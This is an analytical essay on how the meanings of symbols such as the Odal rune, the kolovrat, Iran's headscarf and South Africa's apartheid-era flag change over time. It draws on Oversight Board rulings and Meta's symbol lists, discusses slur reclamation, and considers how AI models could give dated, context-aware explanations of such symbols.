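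Meta removed this post for referring to white nationalism. The Board upheld the removal for a different reason. A majority thought that the post's references to an army, a hoped-for awakening and death showed an intent to glorify white nationalism. A minority argued that Slavic pride also has cultural and historical meanings and doesn't automatically imply white nationalism. They would have left the post up, and suggested that Meta could have stopped recommending it to other users instead.

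The Odal rune comes from an alphabet used across much of Europe before the Latin alphabet replaced it. The Board dates this change to the seventh century, although Scandinavians kept carving runes for centuries afterwards. The Nazis appropriated the rune, and neo-Nazis and other white supremacists now use it to represent ideas about an "Aryan race".

In October 2024 a user put the rune in the caption of a set of selfies. The selfies showed a woman wearing an iron cross with a swastika on it and a T-shirt printed with an AK-47 rifle and "Defend Europe", a slogan of white supremacist and anti-migrant groups. The slogan was in Fraktur, an old German typeface sometimes associated with Nazis. The caption repeated the slogan as a hashtag and surrounded the rune with hearts, a flexed arm and characters that formed a rifle.

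The Board recorded no dissent. It reasoned that each signal might be acceptable alone, but that together they explicitly glorified white supremacy, so the post had to be removed. The swastika on the necklace makes this a fairly easy case, however. Without the necklace, the post would have been a better test of how weak signals add up.

The remaining post, from February 2024, advertised prints of an artwork showing an Odal rune wrapped around a sword. It included a quotation about blood and fate from Ernst Jünger, a German soldier and author who was a nationalist but also criticized the Nazi party. The caption gave a selective early history of the rune, left out the Nazis, and called it a symbol of "heritage, homeland, and family".

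Meta found the quotation harder to assess than the rest of the post but left the post up, and the Board agreed. The Board accepted that the sword could suggest violence but said that a single indicator was not enough. A suspicious viewer could have counted others, including the quotation and the lack of any mention of the Nazis. The Board evidently asked whether each possible signal pointed to a hateful ideology in that post, rather than just counting them, and it found the description of the rune "seemingly neutral". But a neo-Nazi who wanted to avoid removal could have written the same caption as an artist who liked runes, so the ruling shows only that the evidence was too weak to justify removal, not that the artist's intentions were innocent.

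None of the three users sent the Board a statement, so it had to infer their intentions from the posts and from research it commissioned. The Board also received 100 public comments, but 95 came from the United States and Canada and only one from Europe, even though it lists the cases under Germany, Serbia, Slovakia and the Czech Republic. So the comments are poor evidence of how people near the users would have read the symbols.

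### Meta's three lists

Meta told the Board that it sorts symbols associated with banned groups and ideologies into three lists. The list a symbol is on determines what happens to a post before anyone has studied it closely. In the table, a strike is a penalty recorded against the user's account.

| Symbols on the list | Usual treatment | Image without a caption or other context | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
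| Notorious symbols that banned groups use "routinely and heavily" (very short list) | Remove | Remove, with a strike if the symbol is the main focus | None given |
| Symbols that appear mostly in connection with a banned group or ideology (much longer list) | Remove, unless the context is allowed, such as political discussion | Remove without a strike | Kolovrat |
| Symbols that are also common in benign use (very short list) | Leave up, unless specialists find a hateful context | Remove without a strike | Odal rune |

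Meta removes any post that glorifies, supports or represents a banned group or ideology and gives the account a strike, whichever list the symbol is on. The disagreement over the kolovrat post matters partly because the account would normally avoid a strike if the post were treated as an unclear reference rather than glorification.

The rules treat posts without captions oddly when the symbol is common in benign use. An Odal rune posted with a selective history can stay up, but a picture of the same rune without words should come down. Many such pictures probably stay up anyway, because Meta reviews these symbols only when a post reaches its specialists. Posts with other symbols don't always get the usual treatment either. The kolovrat post stayed online for more than eight years, though Meta may not have listed the symbol until partway through that time.

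Meta continuously updates the long middle list, but it told the Board that it had not completed a systematic audit of either short list. A reversal in a symbol's meaning would do the most damage on the short lists, because reviewers would keep removing a notorious symbol after people had reclaimed it, and ordinary reviewers would keep leaving up a mostly benign symbol after it had become mostly hateful.

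The Board noted that the use of symbols may change and made four recommendations:

- Meta should publish its internal definition of "references".
- It should set up an evidence-based process for putting symbols on each list, audit the lists periodically, and remove symbols that no longer qualify.
- It should build a system to detect surges in mistaken removals involving listed symbols.
- It should explain publicly how it creates and enforces the lists.

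The Board also suggested studying how people on Meta's platforms use symbols in different languages and regions. This would resemble the research on dated text, but Meta could examine images as well as words.

### What Meta has done since

In its reply, *Symbols Adopted By Dangerous Organizations* (2025), Meta accepted the recommendation about "references" and agreed only to assess whether the other three were feasible. It acknowledged that the use of symbols may change and said it would consider how to remove them from the lists.

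Meta also pointed to an existing system that compares new posts with stored collections of banned images and alerts staff when a stored image starts to match many acceptable posts. This could help when a hostile symbol has become benign, because the mistaken removals would accumulate and trigger an alert, but it would not help when a benign symbol has turned hostile, because nobody would have stored the image.

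Progress on the four recommendations has been slow. In a report released in March 2026, Meta listed all four as "in progress" and was still assessing the feasibility of the same three. In October 2026, its published policy still lacked the fuller definition of "references" that the Board had already quoted in its decision. That definition covers incidental depictions and symbols, which the public wording doesn't mention.

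Meta has made more progress with words. The same progress report describes an annual audit of Meta's slur lists, with advice from outside organizations in high-risk countries. Meta also used to presume that "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr", always broke the rules when it referred to someone on the company's list of dangerous individuals. The Board told Meta to drop that presumption, and its new internal guidance requires further evidence. Meta now removes such a post if it also shows a weapon, states an intention to use or carry one, or refers to an attack that Meta has listed. News reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation remain exempt.

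### South Africa's apartheid-era flag

Seven weeks before its ruling on the kolovrat and the Odal rune, the Oversight Board decided *Posts Displaying South Africa's Apartheid-Era Flag* (2025), a case about two Facebook posts from the weeks before South Africa's May 2024 election. The orange, white and blue flag was the national flag from 1928, twenty years before the government formally adopted apartheid, until 1994.

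One post showed a white soldier holding the flag and asked people to share it if they had "served under this flag". The other combined the flag with pictures such as one of a whites-only beach. Its caption recalled the "good old days" and told readers to "read between the lines", followed by a winking face and an "OK" hand sign, which white supremacists sometimes use as a code. This second post had about two million views, and 184 users reported it.

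All the members agreed that the flag could not be separated from apartheid and that both posts broke the policy on dangerous organizations. The majority considered the posts unclear references to white separatism, while the minority thought they glorified it. But the majority also concluded that removing the posts would restrict speech too much, because neither was likely to cause imminent violence or discrimination, so both stayed up.

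The minority argued that in South Africa, showing the flag without condemning it could only mean support for segregation. They cited the Nelson Mandela Foundation, the South African Human Rights Commission, and what they considered white supremacist comments under the posts. Meta had given the flag a wider range of meanings, including memories of military service and other personal experiences. Both can be right, because an old soldier might well have such memories in mind, while the minority was describing how other South Africans would understand the flag.

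In both rulings, members considered more than what the symbol meant. They disagreed about whether the kolovrat post broke the rules, but it was removed after fewer than 100 views. They all agreed that the flag posts broke the rules, but those stayed online even though they had hundreds of thousands of views or more. The outcomes differed mainly because the majorities saw a possible call to violence in "Slavic Army" and none in the flag posts.

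### What carries over to a language model

Meta's lists and a model's default reading of a symbol both provide a starting assumption that goes out of date unless someone checks it. Meta can correct a list by moving one entry, but a model's default comes from associations spread throughout its training text, so developers first have to find out what the default is.

The Board's practice of looking for several signals also applies to language models, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that one in ten posts with a certain symbol is hateful, and that each of several signals is three times as common in hateful posts as in others. If the signals vary independently within each group, one signal raises the probability that a post is hateful to 25%, two raise it to 50%, and three to 75%. If the symbol becomes more hostile, so that half of the posts with it are hateful, one signal is enough to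 reach 75%. An outdated assumption about how common hateful use is can therefore distort a reading as much as missing two signals.

Real signals often overlap. "Defend Europe" on a T-shirt and the same words in a hashtag are nearly one signal, so a system that counted them separately would be too confident. A badly chosen signal can also mislead. The Intercept (2026) reports that Meta now penalizes posts that combine "antifa", short for antifascist, with certain "threat signals", including references to historical violence and even historical wars. Applied as written, the rule could restrict a post that compared today's movement with the antifascism of the Second World War. Explanations of a symbol's history often mention past violence, so a model that treated such references as a sign of hostility would be most likely to flag the fullest explanations.

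Meta's default for unclear cases is a poor guide for an assistant, which has more ways to respond than a platform does. Platforms have some intermediate options, such as showing a post to fewer people, and the majority in the flag case urged Meta to use them more, but a platform must still either leave the post up or take it down. An assistant asked about an Odal rune in an uncaptioned photograph can explain that the rune is used both as a Nazi emblem and as an innocent letter, and say what further evidence would help.

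An assistant also has to meet a higher standard of accuracy than someone posting on Instagram. Meta's rules allowed the caption on the rune artwork even though it didn't mention the Nazis. The same explanation from an assistant would be misleading, because a user who relied on it might order the print or a tattoo without knowing how other people would read the symbol.

Meta applies its current policies to everything on its platforms, however old, because people can still see it. That is reasonable for deciding what users should see today. But a historian who asks what the kolovrat post meant in 2016 needs evidence from around that time, and the Board did not discuss whether the symbol's meaning had changed since then.

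A model trained only on the outcomes of these rulings would learn that the kolovrat was hateful and the apartheid-era flag was acceptable, although no member of the Board described the flag as harmless. The written reasons are much more informative, as they include who read the symbol in which way and which details changed the verdict. Researchers could also use them to build tests, for example by removing the sword or the swastika from a description of a post and checking whether a model's interpretation changes sensibly. Five posts are far too few to measure a model's accuracy, and Meta or its users chose them because they were contentious, so they don't show how people ordinarily use these symbols.

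## How a model should describe a reversed symbol

The developer of an assistant that explains symbols has to decide what a good explanation contains. OpenAI and Anthropic have published guidance on contested political questions that covers part of this, but it mostly concerns present-day disagreements. People may also disagree about a reversed symbol only because they are describing what it meant in different years.

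### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written

In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) asked models to take an objective point of view by default. On most moral questions, a model should give relevant context, including laws, social norms and differing cultural perspectives, without taking a stance. It should give each significant view attention in proportion to how widely people accept it and how good the evidence for it is. But it should plainly call slavery and genocide wrong, and should not pretend to be neutral when there is no valid opposing view.

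A model that gives each view space in proportion to its acceptance has to consider which population accepts it and when. In 1978 most observers would have accepted that a chador at a march meant opposition to the government, but few would read one that way now. A model that relied on present-day acceptance could leave the protest meaning out of an answer about 1978.

One of OpenAI's examples has a similar gap. A user asks about the jirga, a council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. The approved answer explains why communities value it and mentions human rights criticism, while the rejected answer adds that modern courts should probably replace it. An answer about the headscarf could follow the approved pattern, respecting believers and mentioning critics, without saying that the garment's relation to the state had reversed.

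OpenAI's 2025 rule on honesty is more directly useful. OpenAI considers a model to be lying by omission if it deliberately withholds information that would materially change the user's understanding. A model that called the Odal rune a sign of heritage and deliberately left out its use by the Nazis would break this rule, though it is hard to establish whether a language model's omission is deliberate.

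OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models need to understand people's intentions well enough to use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that objectivity remains a strong default. A user can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer one from what it thinks the user wants to hear. A new subsection covers how the model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want.

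In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes the guidance that a model should respond to an ambiguous request by covering all the likely meanings if it can, and ask for clarification when it needs to. He also quotes a warning that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency.

These passages suggest that a model may use context to work out which question a user is asking, but not which side's answer they would like. If a user's earlier messages are about a thesis on the 1979 revolution, the model can reasonably assume that a question about the chador concerns that period. But it should not call the headscarf oppression because the messages suggest the user is an exiled monarchist, or free choice because they suggest the user is a devout student. One reason, given in OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026),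 is that only an explicit instruction can override a default such as objectivity, so that any change of perspective stays visible.

The 2025 passage on objectivity does not mention meanings that change over time, and neither Newsroom America nor Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, describes any new guidance on them. OpenAI points out that a public rule helps people tell whether a model's behaviour is a bug or a feature. Without one, a user who gets an answer about the headscarf that doesn't say which period it describes can't easily tell whether the omission is intended. A worked example in the Spec would help, and it would be harder than many of those added in October, which Mowshowitz complains have such obvious answers that they teach little about difficult cases.

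Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes the character and values the company wants the model to have. According to the online essay *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic rules out a short list of actions that nearly everyone condemns and otherwise mostly avoids taking a stand on specific values. One aim is for people "across the political spectrum" to see Claude as fair and trustworthy. But the political spectrum varies by place and time. In 1978 secular leftists and Islamists in Iran were allies against the Shah, and by March 1979 many of them opposed each other over veiling. To be fair to both sides, a model first has to know what the sides were at the time and place it is describing.

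Anthropic says in its work on political even-handedness that Claude should offer balanced information, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. It should also be able to pass the *Ideological Turing Test*, which means describing each side's views in a way that side would recognize and support.

That test could apply to people in the past. A model should explain why a student wore a chador in 1978 in terms she would have recognized that year, before she knew what the revolution would bring. Researchers could check the explanation against leaflets, letters and interviews from the time. Anthropic's tests of even-handedness compare a model's answers to pairs of requests from opposing political sides. A model could do perfectly by arguing equally well for and against the veil, even if it took every argument from the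 debates of 2022. Pairs of requests that ask about different dates would reveal this problem.

The guidance on consensus leaves another gap. Nobody seriously disputes that the Odal rune was a letter and later a Nazi emblem, so a model that gives several perspectives only where people disagree might mention just one of these facts.

### Five possible rules

A model following a *current-meaning rule* gives a symbol's most common meaning today. People often ask about a symbol because they are about to wear it, buy it or complain about it, and people today will judge them by what it means now, whatever they intended. The rule is also brief and fairly easy to check with a survey. Its main weakness is that "most common" could mean most common among Iranians, among everyone in the world or in the text a model learned from, and these may give different answers.

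Under an *original-meaning rule*, a model gives a symbol's earliest known meaning. This prevents a small group of extremists from taking over a symbol just by using it conspicuously. If models taught every user to see a rune as hateful, they could speed up the takeover and leave people who use the rune innocently without a symbol to display. Hindus, Buddhists and Jains still use the swastika with its older meaning. But the earliest meaning is often uncertain. The surviving lists of rune names come from manuscripts written centuries after people first carved the letters, so even "inherited land", the usual translation of Odal, is partly a reconstruction.

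An *insiders' rule* has the model describe a symbol by what it means to the people who use it. They know what they intend, and outsiders have often gotten it wrong, as when viewers abroad took the scarf-burning of 2022 for a rejection of Islam. Zaghouani argues that models should represent political concepts as people use them within a local political culture. His example is *shura*, an Arabic word for consultation that carries a religious and communal authority missing from the English "deliberation". But insiders disagree and sometimes lie. Neo-Nazis who use the Odal rune are insiders too, and many of them would describe it as heritage.

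A *dated-answer rule* requires a model's answer to include what the symbol meant, to whom and when. Researchers can check each part against sources from the period, and people who disagree about the symbol's present meaning may still accept the history. The answer also helps users interpret other material, such as an old photograph. However, it takes longer to read, and the model needs reliable evidence about several groups and periods.

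Under a *context rule*, the model tries to infer the relevant meaning from the conversation and asks the user when that meaning is unclear. The same sentence can come from a novelist, a police officer or someone about to get a tattoo, and no fixed answer suits all of them. One short question may replace several paragraphs of explanation. But too many questions are tiresome, and a model that adapts to the user can end up flattering them.

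### Three requests

The table shows roughly how a model would respond to three requests if it followed each rule strictly.

| Rule | "What does the headscarf stand for in Iran?" | "Is it offensive to display this rune?" (the Odal rune) | "Write a scene set in Tehran in 1978 in which a student puts on a veil." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current meaning | State control over women | Yes or no, depending on which use the model takes to be more common | She gives in to religious pressure |
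| Original meaning | Modesty and religious duty | No, it is a letter | She acts out of piety |
| Insiders' meaning | Faith, habit or obedience, depending on the woman | No, according to pagans and neo-Nazis alike | She has her own reason, which may be any of several |
| Dated answer | Protest in 1978, compliance a few years later, a mixed picture in 2026 | It was a letter, then a Nazi emblem, and now has both hateful and innocent uses | She has a reason that fits 1978, but the narrator may explain too much |
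| Context | Which period or group do you mean? | Where do you want to display it, and why? | No question needed |

For the headscarf, the dated answer is the most useful. It can also be short:

> The meaning of the veil in Iran depends on the woman and the period. Many women wear it out of faith or habit. In 1978 some also wore it to protest against the Shah, whose father had banned it. The Islamic Republic made it compulsory in the early 1980s, and leaving it off became a form of protest. In 2026 enforcement is patchy and some women go bareheaded to pro-government rallies, so neither choice reliably shows a woman's politics.

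Asking which period the user means would be less helpful, because someone who asks such a broad question may not know that the period matters. The current-meaning rule would suit a different question, such as whether a tourist needs to pack a headscarf for Tehran next month. That user needs to know the law, how strictly the authorities enforce it and what other visitors do, but not what the headscarf meant in 1978.

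The question about the rune calls for practical advice. If the user hasn't attached a picture or named the rune, the model has to ask which it is. If it is the Odal rune, the model might begin by saying that many people won't recognize it, but some will take it for a neo-Nazi sign whatever the user intends, and that some displays of it can be illegal in Germany. The model could then ask where the user plans to put it. This reply combines a little history with the context rule, and it gives the user the most important warning even if they never answer.

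Asking whether a symbol is "offensive" also combines several questions. Zaghouani recommends that systems for analysing political claims separate factual verification, rhetorical analysis and normative judgment. For the rune, the factual question is who uses it and who objects. The rhetorical question is what this particular display would convey, which could depend on the kind of signals the Oversight Board considered in its Odal rune decision. The normative question is whether the user should display it anyway, and the model can mostly leave that to them.

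Whether the model should ask before answering depends on the stakes. Let p be the probability that its best guess about the user's situation is right, W the cost to the user of an answer that rests on a wrong guess, and A the cost of having to answer a question first. Asking is worthwhile when:

(1 − p) × W > A

If p is 0.8, asking the extra question is worthwhile only when the harm from a wrong answer is more than five times the inconvenience of the question. A person doing a crossword would probably prefer a quick answer, while a person choosing a tattoo can spare ten seconds for a question. A partial answer followed by a question, like the one above, reduces both the harm and the inconvenience.

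The request for a scene already gives the date and the place, so the model should write it. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI asks models to help with creative work without imposing an objective point of view, so the scene doesn't need to balance several opinions of the veil. But the student does need a reason for wearing it that someone could have had in 1978. She might be a secular engineering student who borrows her grandmother's chador for a march and can't work out how to keep it closed. Or she might be a believer who has worn one since childhood and is surprised that her classmates now admire it.

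Neither student could know that the state would soon make covering compulsory, although one of them might fear it. The current-meaning rule would tend to produce a scene about submission, with a conflict from a later decade. The dated-answer rule could also spoil the scene if the narrator stopped to explain what the chador would come to mean. GPT-4o added similar disclaimers when researchers asked it to write as if it were 1914. An author may want that irony, but the request doesn't include it.

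For all three requests, a model therefore needs to know what a symbol meant at different times, but how much of that history it includes should depend on the context. It can state the history when someone asks what a symbol stands for, reduce it to a warning when someone is about to act, and leave it unstated in fiction. The original-meaning rule and the insiders' rule each supply part of the history but mislead when used alone, so they work better as sources of material than as rules.

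### Who has the standing to change a meaning

The insiders' rule depends on who counts as an insider, and philosophers have debated a similar question about slurs. Many hold that only members of the group a slur targets can reclaim it. Claudia Bianchi offers one explanation in *Slurs and appropriation* (2014). On her account, a speaker who uses a slur in a friendly way echoes the hostile use while showing that they reject it. Listeners can recognize the rejection more easily when the speaker belongs to the targeted group.

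In *Who Reclaims Slurs?* (2022), Bianca Cepollaro and Dan López de Sa question whether speakers must always belong to the targeted group to reclaim a slur. The pink triangle gives their doubt some support. Straight people who joined the AIDS campaigns of the 1980s wore it too, and it would be strange to say they used it as the Nazis had. But a permissive rule makes it easier for people to use a slur abusively and call it solidarity. Members of the targeted group suffer most when listeners misjudge a speaker's intent, which seems a good reason to give their views extra weight.

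*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* quotes the writer Jabari Asim, who leaves the choice about using the n-word to each individual. His position fits the disagreement among the study's annotators better than any view that a community decides as one. But deciding how to use a word gives an individual little control over how others hear it.

In *The successes of reclamation* (2023), Cepollaro and López de Sa examine what it means for reclamation to succeed. The slurs in *IYKYK* show why success is hard to define. The b-word now appears in the names of restaurants and a lip balm, and people of every gender use it to express both friendship and hate. The n-word remains taboo for outsiders, though many Black Americans use it among themselves. Neither reclamation has succeeded if success means that anyone can use the word harmlessly, but both have if it means that the targeted group has a friendly use of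 its own, at least for the members who want one.

A model could also mistake frequent, relaxed use of a slur for reclamation. In the early 2000s the anti-gay f-word was common in American entertainment and everyday speech because casual homophobia was normal. It became less acceptable in the mid-2010s as gay and trans people became more visible.

*IYKYK* adopts the philosopher Robin Jeshion's distinction between *insular* reclamation, which expresses camaraderie within a group, and *pride* reclamation, which expresses the dignity of belonging to it. Pride reclamation usually addresses outsiders as well, so it makes sense to ask whether they have accepted the new meaning. "Queer studies", for example, is a public name that an assistant can use like any other. An insular use can succeed without outsiders ever adopting it. An assistant belongs to none of these groups, so it has no obvious standing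 to address a user that way, but it can explain, translate or quote such a use, or write it as a character's dialogue.

The right to change a symbol's meaning matters less when describing a change than when joining in one. American conservatives gave "woke" its mocking sense without the permission of the Black Americans who had used it before, but that sense is still real, and a model should report it. The model can also report that many people consider the change a misappropriation, which is a separate claim about whether those conservatives had the right to make it.

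For flags, runes and garments, the targeted group is often unclear. Modern pagans who want to reclaim the Odal rune are not usually the people the Nazis used it against, so they lack the standing a gay man has to reclaim the pink triangle. They can instead appeal to an older or religious use. Hindus have a much stronger claim of that kind to the swastika because they never stopped using it, whereas modern paganism is a revival after a long break. A descendant of people the Nazis murdered might reasonably reply that earlier use doesn't settle whether neighbours should have to see the symbol.

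At least two groups of Iranian women have been harmed over the headscarf. Police tore chadors off some women in the 1930s, and the Islamic Republic has punished others for uncovered hair. A woman who wears a scarf in memory of her grandmother and a woman who burned hers in 2022 both have a direct claim to say what it means. A model that simply defers to insiders has no way to choose between them, but an answer that says when each thing happened can describe both experiences without treating either woman as speaking for the other.

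### Objections to giving a dated answer

A list of meanings can create false balance. "Neo-Nazis, pagans and type designers use the Odal rune" is true, but it gives the three groups equal weight. A model can reduce the problem by stating how common each use is, or by saying that nobody has counted. Meta lists the rune among symbols with common benign uses, which suggests that innocent use is not rare on its platforms, but it gives no figure. Harm matters as well as frequency. Even if only one display in ten were hateful, a Jewish family that found the rune on a neighbour's door would have reason to worry. A developer still has to decide how to weigh frequency against harm, even if the model's answer dates each use.

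An explanation of a symbol's origins can be accurate about the distant past but misleading about the present. Extremists benefit when an explanation of a rune stops before the 20th century. A reasonable test, suggested by OpenAI's rule against material omissions, is whether knowing about the missing period would change what the user does. Someone considering a tattoo needs to know about the Nazis. A Hindu family who ask how to draw a swastika in coloured powder for Diwali almost certainly know already, and a lecture about Hitler would treat their religious practice as suspect. But a brief warning would be useful if they planned to paint it on the front of a house in Berlin.

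A model can include a date in a practical answer without giving a history lesson. Some people object that history is padding when the question is practical, and in many possible answers it would be. A user who asks whether to wear a badge to work tomorrow shouldn't have to read about the Iron Age first. But "Probably not, because since the 1930s many people have associated it with the Nazis" gives the reason in one sentence. Developers may need to reward this brevity deliberately, because raters who like thorough answers could teach a model to include every period it knows. Preference drift could instead teach a model to leave out older meanings, if current raters came to see any mention of them as an excuse.

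The hardest objection to answer is that a symbol's meaning can change after a model's training cutoff. The model can't identify such changes from its training data, and it may not search the web for them. Developers could make a search the default for symbols that are in the news, as an assistant already needs one for share prices. Without a search, the model's answer can at least include how recent its information is.

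Dating the claims in an answer limits how much of it goes out of date when a symbol's meaning changes. "The headscarf signals loyalty to the state" can become false without warning, but "in 1988 many Iranians read the chador as loyalty to the state" will be as true in 2040 as it is now. Only the part about the present goes out of date, and a user who sees "as of 2025" knows to check that part.
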